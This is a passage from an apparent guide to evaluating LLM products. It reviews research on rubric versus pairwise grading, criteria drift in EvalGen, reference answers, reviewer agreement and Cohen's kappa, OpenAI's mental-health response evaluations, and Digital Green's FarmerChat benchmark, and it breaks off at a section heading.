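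In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches, direct comparison and rubric scoring, with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers, so they knew the intended order. Lawyers who compared two answers preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and took a median of 1.9 minutes. Lawyers who scored answers against an expert-written rubric took 4.7 minutes per answer and got the order right 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, their scores were tied about three-quarters of the time.

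The better answers were also longer, which may explain part of comparison's lead over the rubrics. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about 66% of comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' unadjusted 54%. Removing the whole share probably overcorrects, though, because length may be part of what makes legal work good. The rubrics also came from a collection compiled in 2024, before the answers existed, and they might have done better if someone had revised them after reading some of the answers.

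Model graders have a similar weakness. In experiments for *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), making a worse answer longer or more assertive often made it win a side-by-side comparison, while separate scores were less affected. People's preferences can also be unstable. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends allowing ties, because forcing reviewers to choose between nearly identical outputs adds noise.

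Written critiques give reasons, but reviewers don't always write them. About a third of the suggestions for improvement that Ling and colleagues collected were blank or at most five words long. Comments can also contradict grades. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes gave the same answer a good score and a negative comment.

For most teams, pass/fail grades with a sentence explaining each failure are a sensible default, because they show how many responses fail and why. Comparing outputs is better for choosing between two versions of a prompt, provided someone also checks that the winner is good enough to release.

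### The EvalGen study

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool meant to help developers check whether automatic graders' judgments match their own standards. They built it inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts, and described it in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a paper for the UIST conference on user interfaces.

A user of EvalGen starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. The user can write criteria by hand, grade at least five outputs before setting criteria, or ask GPT-4 to suggest them. After editing the list, the user chooses whether code or a model should check each criterion, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. While these run, the user marks outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's grades, then shows the results on a report card.

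The match depends on coverage, *c*, which is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, *f*, which is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake. EvalGen combines them as the harmonic mean of *c* and 1 − *f*, which is 2*c*(1 − *f*) / (*c* + 1 − *f*). In a test on 100 product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, for a score of 66%. SPADE, an earlier tool that chose criteria without human input, used nine checks and caught only 49% at the same false failure rate. On a second task, extracting facts from 84 medical calls, both tools caught a third of the bad outputs. Human choice of criteria helped on one of the two tasks, but checks that reject about two in five good descriptions would be hard to use.

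The researchers then watched nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built language-model products. In the supplied task, a prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in one sentence, and include no hashtags. Six participants asked for suggested criteria immediately, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions.

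Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required the entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused a different problem. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes gave the name without the symbol, and was no longer sure what the ban covered. Another wanted nothing extracted from "#Nike", while a third was happy with "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, which looked for the # character and matched the third's grades but not the second's.

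Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4.

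Some criteria also depend on the outputs a reviewer has seen. The prompt said not to extract hashtags, but the question of what to do with "Nike" came up only because the model handled hashtags inconsistently. A new model or prompt will produce different outputs, which may raise questions the old rubric doesn't answer.

Nine people in one short session can't show how common criteria drift is, or whether it eventually stops. The researchers doubt it would stop with more time, and compare graders to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Most participants were also grading a task someone else had chosen, so they probably started with weaker views than a benefits caseworker would.

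Other studies have also found that it can be hard to write criteria before seeing outputs. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners while they wrote criteria for news headlines. One struggled because the tool asked for criteria before showing any headlines. Attune, a tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), instead derives criteria from the outputs by identifying what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

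But practice doesn't necessarily make people better at grading. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds, but not clearly more accurate. They confused criteria meant to be separate, and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources instead of whether the sources were real or relevant.

### When the rubric changes, old grades may be wrong

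Most requirements in a rubric written before anyone has read an output will need revision. Some can be firm from the start, such as a legal duty or a rule against mentioning competitors.

Suppose 90 of 100 replies passed the original savings criterion. After the rewrite, reviewers grade 100 new replies and pass 75. The chatbot may have become worse, or 15 of the old replies that passed might also fail under the new wording. The team can find out only by regrading the old batch. If the team recorded a separate grade for each criterion, it has to regrade only the savings criterion. Several EvalGen participants asked to grade each criterion separately, which the tool didn't allow.

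### Can a team fit the standard to its product?

A team that can change its criteria after seeing the outputs could keep changing them until the product passes. The EvalGen study gives this concern some support, because the participants who went from "all proper nouns" to "most" lowered their standard after seeing the model fall short of it. Those who argued about "#Nike" had instead found an ambiguity in their standard. Shankar and colleagues count both as criteria drift, but only lowering the standard makes the model look better when its outputs have not improved.

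The objection is a good reason to control changes to the rubric, but not to freeze it. If the savings criterion were frozen, replies that give elderly people the wrong limit would keep passing. The team should check whether the reason for each change is about users, such as older users needing the higher limit, or about the product, such as the model rarely meeting the criterion.

Ratings can also change even when the rubric stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. Participants didn't know that the human-written idea was the same in both rounds. Between rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen used the first set of ratings to tune the system that selected the AI ideas. The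 new selection scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each participant's change on that idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The title overstates the result a little. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant, though the corrected figure is compatible with a modest real gain. The study shows more clearly that individual ratings were noisy. A person's score for the same idea had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call the change real. They found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. But they had fixed the list of qualities in advance, so participants could not add or redefine qualities the way the EvalGen users did.

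A product team can copy the safeguard of the unchanged idea by adding some already graded replies to each new batch, with the old grades hidden. If those replies now score higher, the reviewers have become more lenient.

The team should also number each version of the rubric, record what changed and which trace prompted it, and attach the version number to every score. The team could still fool itself, but the record would show how it had changed the rubric. It should compare two versions of the product only under the same version of the rubric. Before writing criteria, it can hold out some traces that nobody reads until the rubric seems finished. If reviewers then need a new exception for every third trace, the rubric fits only the conversations it came from. Once the team has used those traces to revise the rubric, it needs new held-out traces.

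### How teams make reference answers

A criterion applies to many replies, while a reference answer shows what a good reply to one question looks like. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, Google, 2025) distinguishes "golden" reference sets, which people annotate, from "silver" sets, which a model generates. Golden sets are slow and expensive to produce. Silver sets are cheap but need careful human checking, and a team can start with a silver set and gradually correct it into a golden one.

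The questions should resemble what users ask, so Rudd and colleagues suggest drawing on user data, surveys and reported bugs. Someone also has to audit the set, remove outdated entries and record versions. Husain and Shankar add that a test every version passes provides little new information, so teams should run it less often or retire it.

Rudd and colleagues give a standard formula for the size of the set, *n* = *z*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*ε*², where *m* is the expected pass rate, *ε* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A team that expects 80% of answers to pass and wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points needs about 246 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 984. Few teams could manage that many, because each answer takes several hours of expert work.

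### Asking experts to criticize answers instead of writing them

Ling and colleagues at Microsoft tested a cheaper method in a November 2026 study. They wrote 520 questions about public companies and had three chatbots answer each one. Finance professionals saw the three answers side by side, chose the best, and wrote what they liked and what they would improve. In 21 days, 411 people wrote 3,853 critiques, for $15 per person.

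A model then summarized the critiques into a rubric that covered depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and tables, and citations. It also rewrote the answers to the 419 questions in the main round in two ways, once using the experts' comments and once using only their votes, from which it had to infer why the winning answer was better.

For the final test, the researchers used the 50 questions on which the experts had agreed most. Another 100 professionals rated each winning original and its two rewrites without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the rewrites based on comments 7.33, and the rewrites based on votes 7.29. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the rewrites was not, so the written comments had no measurable benefit over votes on average.

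For one question about T-Mobile US's average profit margin over five years, all nine experts preferred the answer with a table. In the final test, that answer scored 5.7, while the rewrite based on comments scored 8.3 and the rewrite based on votes scored 7.8.

After rewriting, weak answers gained up to 4 points, while those originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Rewriting may damage good answers, as the researchers conclude, but chance probably explains some of the pattern. Each question had only about ten raters, so an unusually high score for an original answer was partly luck, and its rewrite would tend to score lower even if it was just as good.

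Critiquing took about 20 minutes of expert time per question, since each question received about seven critiques at two to three minutes each. That is still much less than the two to four hours the researchers estimate an expert needs to write an answer. Their own comparison makes the saving look larger because it counts only one critique of a set of three answers, which takes less than five minutes. Nobody in the study wrote answers from scratch, so it doesn't show that the rewrites are as good as expert-written answers.

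It also doesn't show that they are correct. The participants judged usefulness and presentation, and the side-by-side display may have drawn their attention to tables and headings, which the rewrites often changed. Ling and colleagues warn that a model can introduce false statements while rewriting, and that the method doesn't suit tasks that need exact facts unless someone checks those facts separately. A benefits team could use the method to improve the wording of its reference answers, but someone who knows the policy would have to verify every figure.

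### When one reference answer misleads

In the final test, more than 70% of raters agreed on the best version for only 7 of the 50 questions, and opinion was essentially split on 28. These were the questions on which the first group of experts had agreed most. A team that picked one version as the reference and marked down answers that differed from it would often have penalized answers that many professionals preferred.

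The problem is worse when software compares responses with a reference answer. Rudd and colleagues give an example about the Apollo 11 mission. One response copies the reference answer's phrasing but says the astronauts landed on Mars. Another correctly describes the Moon landing in different words. ROUGE, a common measure that counts shared words and phrases, would score the Mars response higher.

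One recommendation is to use several reference answers for each question, but a team can't write down every good one. For *PairPref* (2026), annotators instead marked every acceptable reply among four candidates. Two annotators chose exactly the same set in 62% of 400 situations. That is better agreement than it may seem, because an exact match required them to agree on all four replies. If the decisions were independent, agreement of about 89% on each reply would produce the same figure.

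For factual questions, the team can replace the model answer with a list of what any good answer must contain. For the savings question, the list might require the answer to say that Indiana has a limit, that the limit is $3,000 or $4,500 depending on the household, and that the state makes the decision. It would also rule out telling the user not to apply. A two-sentence reply and a detailed one could then both pass.

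## How far do qualified reviewers agree on what is good?

The finance professionals who split over the best answer were mostly judging usefulness and presentation. Disagreement matters more when a bad reply could get someone hurt. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers replies to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, may be considering suicide, or are becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Clinicians graded the replies and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. That percentage alone doesn't show whether they agreed much more often than they would have by chance.

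### How OpenAI set and tested its standard

OpenAI first defines the possible harms, measures where they occur, asks outside mental-health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies, changes the model or the product, and then measures again. Its standard is a set of detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each guide explains how to recognize a kind of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like, so it is closer to a rubric than to a failure taxonomy. For example, the guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an attachment that displaces the user's relationships or obligations. In one sample conversation, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model gives a friendly reply, but adds that it is there to supplement what other people give the user, not to replace them.

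More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the model's replies, or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious situations.

| Subject | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Pass rate on automated tests, before and after | Estimated drop in undesired replies in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
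| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

The columns have different baselines. The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering users, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the two GPT-5 versions to August 15 and October 3. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in automated tests fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The different baselines and conversations may explain much of that gap, but a team that saw only the automated scores would have judged the update more favourably. The announcement also gives the clinicians' results only as relative drops, so 39%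 could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to 3%.

The figures for live use are the least certain, because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, of which 100 contain such signs. It correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 messages. More than nine in ten of its flags are therefore false alarms. If a small adjustment to the detector halves the false-alarm rate, the number of flagged messages falls from about 1,090 to 590, even though users' behavior hasn't changed. The estimated quality of the replies may change too, because false alarms now make up a smaller share of the flagged messages.

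*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, reports a prevalence of 0.013% and describes this as converging with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the hospital figure counts documented cases in patients with a psychosis diagnosis, while OpenAI's figures count users and messages. OpenAI also warns that its estimates could change materially. Its tests using deliberately difficult conversations measure progress more precisely, but their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

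OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and reported the results. Imperfect agreement among its clinicians doesn't by itself undermine the improvement, since random grading errors that affect both models equally would make the difference between them look smaller. A fault in the standard would be more serious because every grader would apply it. The announcement doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each reply.

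Outside tests only partly support the claim. *Between Help and Harm* found that gpt-5-nano handled mental-health crises significantly more safely than gpt-4o-mini, though risks remained. Both models are smaller than the ones OpenAI's clinicians compared. In *Beyond Simulations*, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to three versions of GPT-5. On average, GPT-5 answered directly 54% of the time, GPT-5.1 68% and GPT-5.2 60%. The models almost never answered the six riskiest questions directly, except for one that GPT-5.1 answered directly 81% of the time. The averages show that behavior on this subject keeps changing after a company announces a fix, but not that the later versions were less safe, because a direct answer isn't always a bad one.

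OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. These results also come from internal tests, and the announcement doesn't report how far clinicians agreed.

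### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this agreement expected by chance.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 65 + 10 = 75 replies. If their grades were unrelated, both would accept 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the replies and both would reject 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so they would agree on 65% by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

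κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 75% of replies and each accepts half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial". OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as fair, which would mean a kappa of 0.21–0.40 if it is following that convention. Calculating the kappa from their 71–77% agreement would require knowing how many replies each clinician accepted.

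Kappa can mislead too, especially when failures are rare. Suppose both reviewers accept 94 of 100 replies, and each rejects three that the other accepts. They agree 94% of the time, but chance agreement is slightly above 94%, so kappa is just below zero. Both figures are correct, because the reviewers agree that most replies are fine but never agree on a bad one. It therefore helps to report raw agreement next to kappa, and to count how many of the replies rejected by at least one reviewer were rejected by both. In the first example, both reviewers rejected 10 of those 35 replies.

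Small samples also make kappa less certain. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.29 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.53. For more than two reviewers or for ratings on a scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also equal 1 when agreement is perfect and are near 0 when it is no better than chance.

### What studies of clinicians have found

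In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, physicians judged whether replies to health questions met stated criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 pass/fail grades from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases of one reply and one criterion each. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since nearly every case had two graders and 77% of the grades were passes, chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa roughly 0.36. The paper also cites HealthBench's makers as reporting 55–75% agreement between physicians, which is hard to reconcile with a 22.5% split unless they used a different measure.

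Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few harsh graders didn't cause the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 82% came from the particular case or from chance, which the study couldn't separate because no physician graded the same case twice. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a later version called HealthBench Professional contains 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions, each with its own rubric developed by physicians.

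Two studies of mental-health replies reached very different results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists had 90 minutes of training, then rated 360 replies to invented messages on eight qualities, using five-point scales. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) for single ratings, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about those on ADHD.

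In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, three to each conversation, with an alpha of 0.77. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. That isn't far above the 77.5% of HealthBench cases without a split, but these clinicians used four categories fairly evenly, so chance agreement was only about 28%. The three clinicians were still not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

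The rating format may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The six clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, while the psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy. The six also read whole conversations and received feedback after every 30 conversations. But all six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the VERA-MH evaluation, and may already have shared the company's approach to suicide risk.

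Spring Health's experience suggests that preparing reviewers helps them agree. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round in which 15 clinicians graded inconsistently. After that round, the company decided that they needed more structured training. It also revised the rubric before the next round, so the improvement in agreement can't be attributed to training alone.

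### Why reviewers disagree and what to do about it

Reviewers can often find the cause of a disagreement by grading independently and then explaining their grades to each other.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they read an unclear criterion differently. Some criteria are also much harder to apply than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement, although the second figure is very imprecise. *AI Evals* recommends asking which part of the rubric caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next case. The team then adds that rule, or the disputed reply as an example, and regrades the affected replies. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the suicide-risk evaluation, attributes improved agreement between clinicians and model graders to narrower questions and a fixed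 flow. Better wording can reduce disagreement only so far, though. In HealthBench, the criterion being applied explained only about 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Reviewers may also lack context and fill the gap with different assumptions. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." The HealthBench data support this. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference, with a split on 13.4% of cases. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the overall variation in disagreement.

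Showing reviewers the whole trace helps, because an earlier message can make an innocent-looking request alarming. But sometimes the chatbot also lacked the information that reviewers are missing. If reviewers of the Indiana SNAP chatbot learned from a case file that a user's husband was 67, they would be grading the reply on something the chatbot couldn't have known. They should instead apply the revised savings criterion, which lets a reply pass if it gives both limits.

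Some disagreements are just mistakes, such as when a reviewer misses the sentence with the crisis number until a colleague points it out. The team should correct that grade and leave the criterion alone. A team that mixes in already graded replies to detect growing leniency can also use them to see how often such mistakes happen. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with a borderline diagnosis agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Not all of those changes were careless errors, since a borderline case can reasonably go either way.

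The hardest disagreements remain even when reviewers have the same facts and read the criterion the same way. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The reply says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests grounding exercises, recommends seeking help, and asks what feels most frightening.

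Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) would probably mark down OpenAI's sample reply. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, they consulted three psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes/no questions for grading replies to people with psychosis. They mark a reply down if it challenges a delusion, gives advice beyond a referral to professional help, or encourages the user to keep talking, and OpenAI's sample appears to do all three.

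OpenAI wants the model to avoid affirming false beliefs. Reese and colleagues worry that challenging a false belief will lead the user to look for more evidence for it, and note that nobody has shown that language models can safely advise people with psychosis. They also cite guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs, so the dispute is partly about whether a chatbot should attempt what a clinician would.

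Two raters without clinical training applied the seven questions to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. That shows the questions are clear, but it can't establish that challenging a delusion is wrong, since high agreement may only mean that reviewers are following the same rule.

Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't resolve a disagreement about standards. One quality rated in the study by Jafari and colleagues was how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Averaging their scores would give about 3, which wouldn't be an accurate rating by either standard.

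The researchers conclude that more discussion wouldn't have resolved this, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a considered position. They are right about the underlying question, but the psychiatrists could probably have agreed on two parts of the criterion that anyone can check, namely whether a reply stated that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Someone responsible for the product has to decide the remaining question of whether the reminder should be compulsory. The team should record the decision, the reasons and who disagreed.

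Jafari and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to state their clinical approach before they start, and keeping the ratings from different approaches separate. They also recommend treating strong disagreement as a warning that the product should respond more cautiously or involve a person. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, a team can give more weight to reviewers whose approach suits it. This is harder for a general chatbot because its next user might be in crisis or just curious.

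### One expert or several reviewers?

Husain and Shankar think most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one "benevolent dictator", a subject expert who listens to colleagues but makes the final decision about quality. For a mental-health chatbot, that might be a psychologist. Having one decision-maker prevents conflicting grades and makes someone clearly responsible for the standard. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad. They accept that a company working across several fields or cultures may need more reviewers, who should measure their agreement.

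The reason to use several reviewers is that a single expert's grades can be consistent but wrong without anyone noticing. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists rated the same replies on how clearly they conveyed the chatbot's limits, and the most lenient gave an average score of 3.8 while the strictest gave 2.1. If a company had hired only one of these two, its choice would have determined whether it rewrote its system prompt.

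Adding reviewers makes the average rating more stable. For all the ratings in that study combined, reliability rises from 0.27 for one psychiatrist to 0.53 for the average of three. Reaching 0.75 would take about nine psychiatrists, by the standard formula. Few teams could afford that many, and the average might still be a compromise that none of them would defend.

Husain and Shankar's strongest point is that a product can send only one reply, so somebody has to choose. One expert is usually enough for early error analysis or a narrow subject, if the expert knows the users and mistakes are easy to reverse. Several independent reviewers are worth having when a bad reply could seriously harm someone or when professionals are known to disagree. They also matter when the team wants to publish its results or use the grades to check a model grader.

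A team can combine grading by several reviewers with grading by a single expert. Suppose three clinicians independently grade the same 50 replies each month. They calculate their agreement before discussing the grades, because a figure calculated afterwards would mostly reflect how well they had persuaded each other. They then look for the cause of each disagreement. A named expert settles any that remain and grades the replies outside the shared 50 alone. This takes much less time than having everyone grade everything, and the expert learns which decisions colleagues would contest.

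### When to hire annotators

*AI Evals* advises most teams against outsourcing error analysis, although paying outsiders to grade replies gives a small team more capacity, and people who didn't build the product have less reason to grade it leniently. Outside annotators don't know things about the users that the rubric leaves out, and the people who could fix the product stop seeing how it fails. Annotators without shared knowledge of the users may also disagree more, which creates extra work. These concerns are reasonable, but again they rest on consulting experience.

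The guide makes exceptions for mechanical checks, such as whether an email address is valid, and for tasks like translation that require skill but little knowledge of the product. It also allows hiring experts as the team's own reviewers. AnkiHub, a flashcard company, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate answers about medicine. If expert time is scarce, the guide suggests having an expert think aloud while reviewing a few traces, which can reveal a lot in an hour.

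In the study by Reese and colleagues, two raters without specialist training graded consistently, but only after clinicians had helped write the questions and the researchers had refined the ones that caused disagreement in a trial. Hired annotators are therefore better at applying a finished rubric than at discovering what it leaves out. A team that uses them should mix in replies its own expert has already graded and compare the grades. Agreement among the annotators isn't enough, because people given the same instructions can all misread them in the same way.

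## How does a good response depend on who the users are?

The psychiatrists who graded replies to invented messages had to imagine who would receive the replies. A team with real users doesn't have to imagine them, but its reviewers may still know the subject much better than they know the users. An agronomist can confirm that a fertilizer dose is right without knowing whether the farmer understood the advice, could afford the fertilizer, or had asked about fertilizer at all.

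All of these problems come up with FarmerChat, an advice service for smallholders, who typically farm less than two hectares. The nonprofit Digital Green runs it for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, who ask about crops, livestock and pests by voice, text or photo. The service has handled 16 million interactions so far. These figures come from *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a post that Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote for the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

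### What a farmer needs from an answer

A farmer can't act on the advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately". *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), Digital Green's own paper, contrasts it with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. The same question also needs different answers in different places, because rice farmers in Bihar, in eastern India, face different pests and pesticide rules than rice farmers in western Kenya.

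A product for farmers who can't read has to work by voice, which adds steps. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five services in Kenya and Bihar, including FarmerChat, and follows one spoken question through such a system. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a translation model translates it into English. The language model writes an answer from weather data and farming documents. Another translation step turns the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it out 5 to 8 seconds after the farmer stops talking.

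A good response also depends on what data users can afford. When a phone company waived data charges for FarmerChat, queries rose by 31%, though the post reports only an association and something else may have contributed. A video might explain pruning better than a paragraph, but it doesn't help someone who can't pay to load it.

Finally, the farmer has to be able to act on the advice. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five services, half of those who had not applied the advice said they lacked the money or the inputs, such as seed or fertilizer. Even a correct pesticide recommendation may not help a farmer whose nearest shop doesn't stock the product.

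### How Digital Green built its reference set

To choose which questions get reference answers, Digital Green groups farmers' real questions by similarity and prioritizes the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of the volume. It also selects unusual questions, questions where the model's confidence seemed low, and questions that reviewers flagged earlier. Prioritizing common questions is efficient, but questions that only a small group of farmers asks are less likely to get a reference answer.

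Four specialists with 5 to 10 years' experience, including government farm advisers and people who train lead farmers, review the model's replies. They score accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance from 1 to 5, mark what is wrong, and write a corrected version, which becomes the reference answer. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the replies, and a senior agronomist settles any difference of more than one point. Another 10% of the queue is replies they have already scored, to check whether their standards have drifted. Any reply that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out a required safety instruction is excluded.

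The reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on questions such as timing or whether to use organic or chemical methods. When both approaches are legitimate, Digital Green records both. The paper doesn't describe any step where ordinary farmers judge the answers.

Experts also review logs of live conversations, and their ratings guide the next revision. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming*, written in the service's early days, reported that Digital Green manually reviewed 15% of its logs. At the present scale of 16 million interactions, 15% would be 2.4 million, so the choice of which logs to read matters much more.

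### What the crop benchmark measured

Digital Green breaks each reference answer into single facts, about nine on average, and measures recall, the share of those facts that appear in the model's reply. "Apply urea after transplanting" doesn't match "apply 60 kg per hectare at 21 days" because it leaves out the amount and the day.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case about 9,600 questions paired with the facts that answer them. It raised the recall of GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 26.2% to 50.3% on 1,197 questions kept out of training. The average reply went from including roughly two and a half of the nine expected facts to a little over four and a half. The think-tank post reports the same gain but describes recall as "correct responses the model retrieved", which could suggest that half the answers were right.

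The post also leaves out precision, the share of facts in the reply that match the reference, which fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. An unmatched fact isn't necessarily false, since the experts may not have mentioned it, but nobody has confirmed it. Singh and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because omitting a precaution or a dose is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is reasonable for a missing precaution, but the measure gives every fact the same weight, and an invented dose could do more harm than several omissions. In a separate check of 200 pesticide questions, the revised system contradicted the reference about three times, compared with six for the baselines, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

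Progress was uneven by crop, according to the post. The paper gives crop scores only after fine-tuning, so it shows which crops the model handles worst but not which improved least. On F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, maize scored 58.5%, rice 54.5%, wheat 52.1% and vegetables 47.1%. Questions about when to harvest vegetables scored 22.7%. The 211 test questions covered 19 combinations of crop and topic, or about 11 each, so that last score is too uncertain to be more than a reason to look closer.

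The benchmark's questions are all in English and about farming in Bihar, while FarmerChat works in 14 languages, according to 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*. The benchmark therefore measures how well the model answers questions that reach it in good English.

### What women's distrust adds

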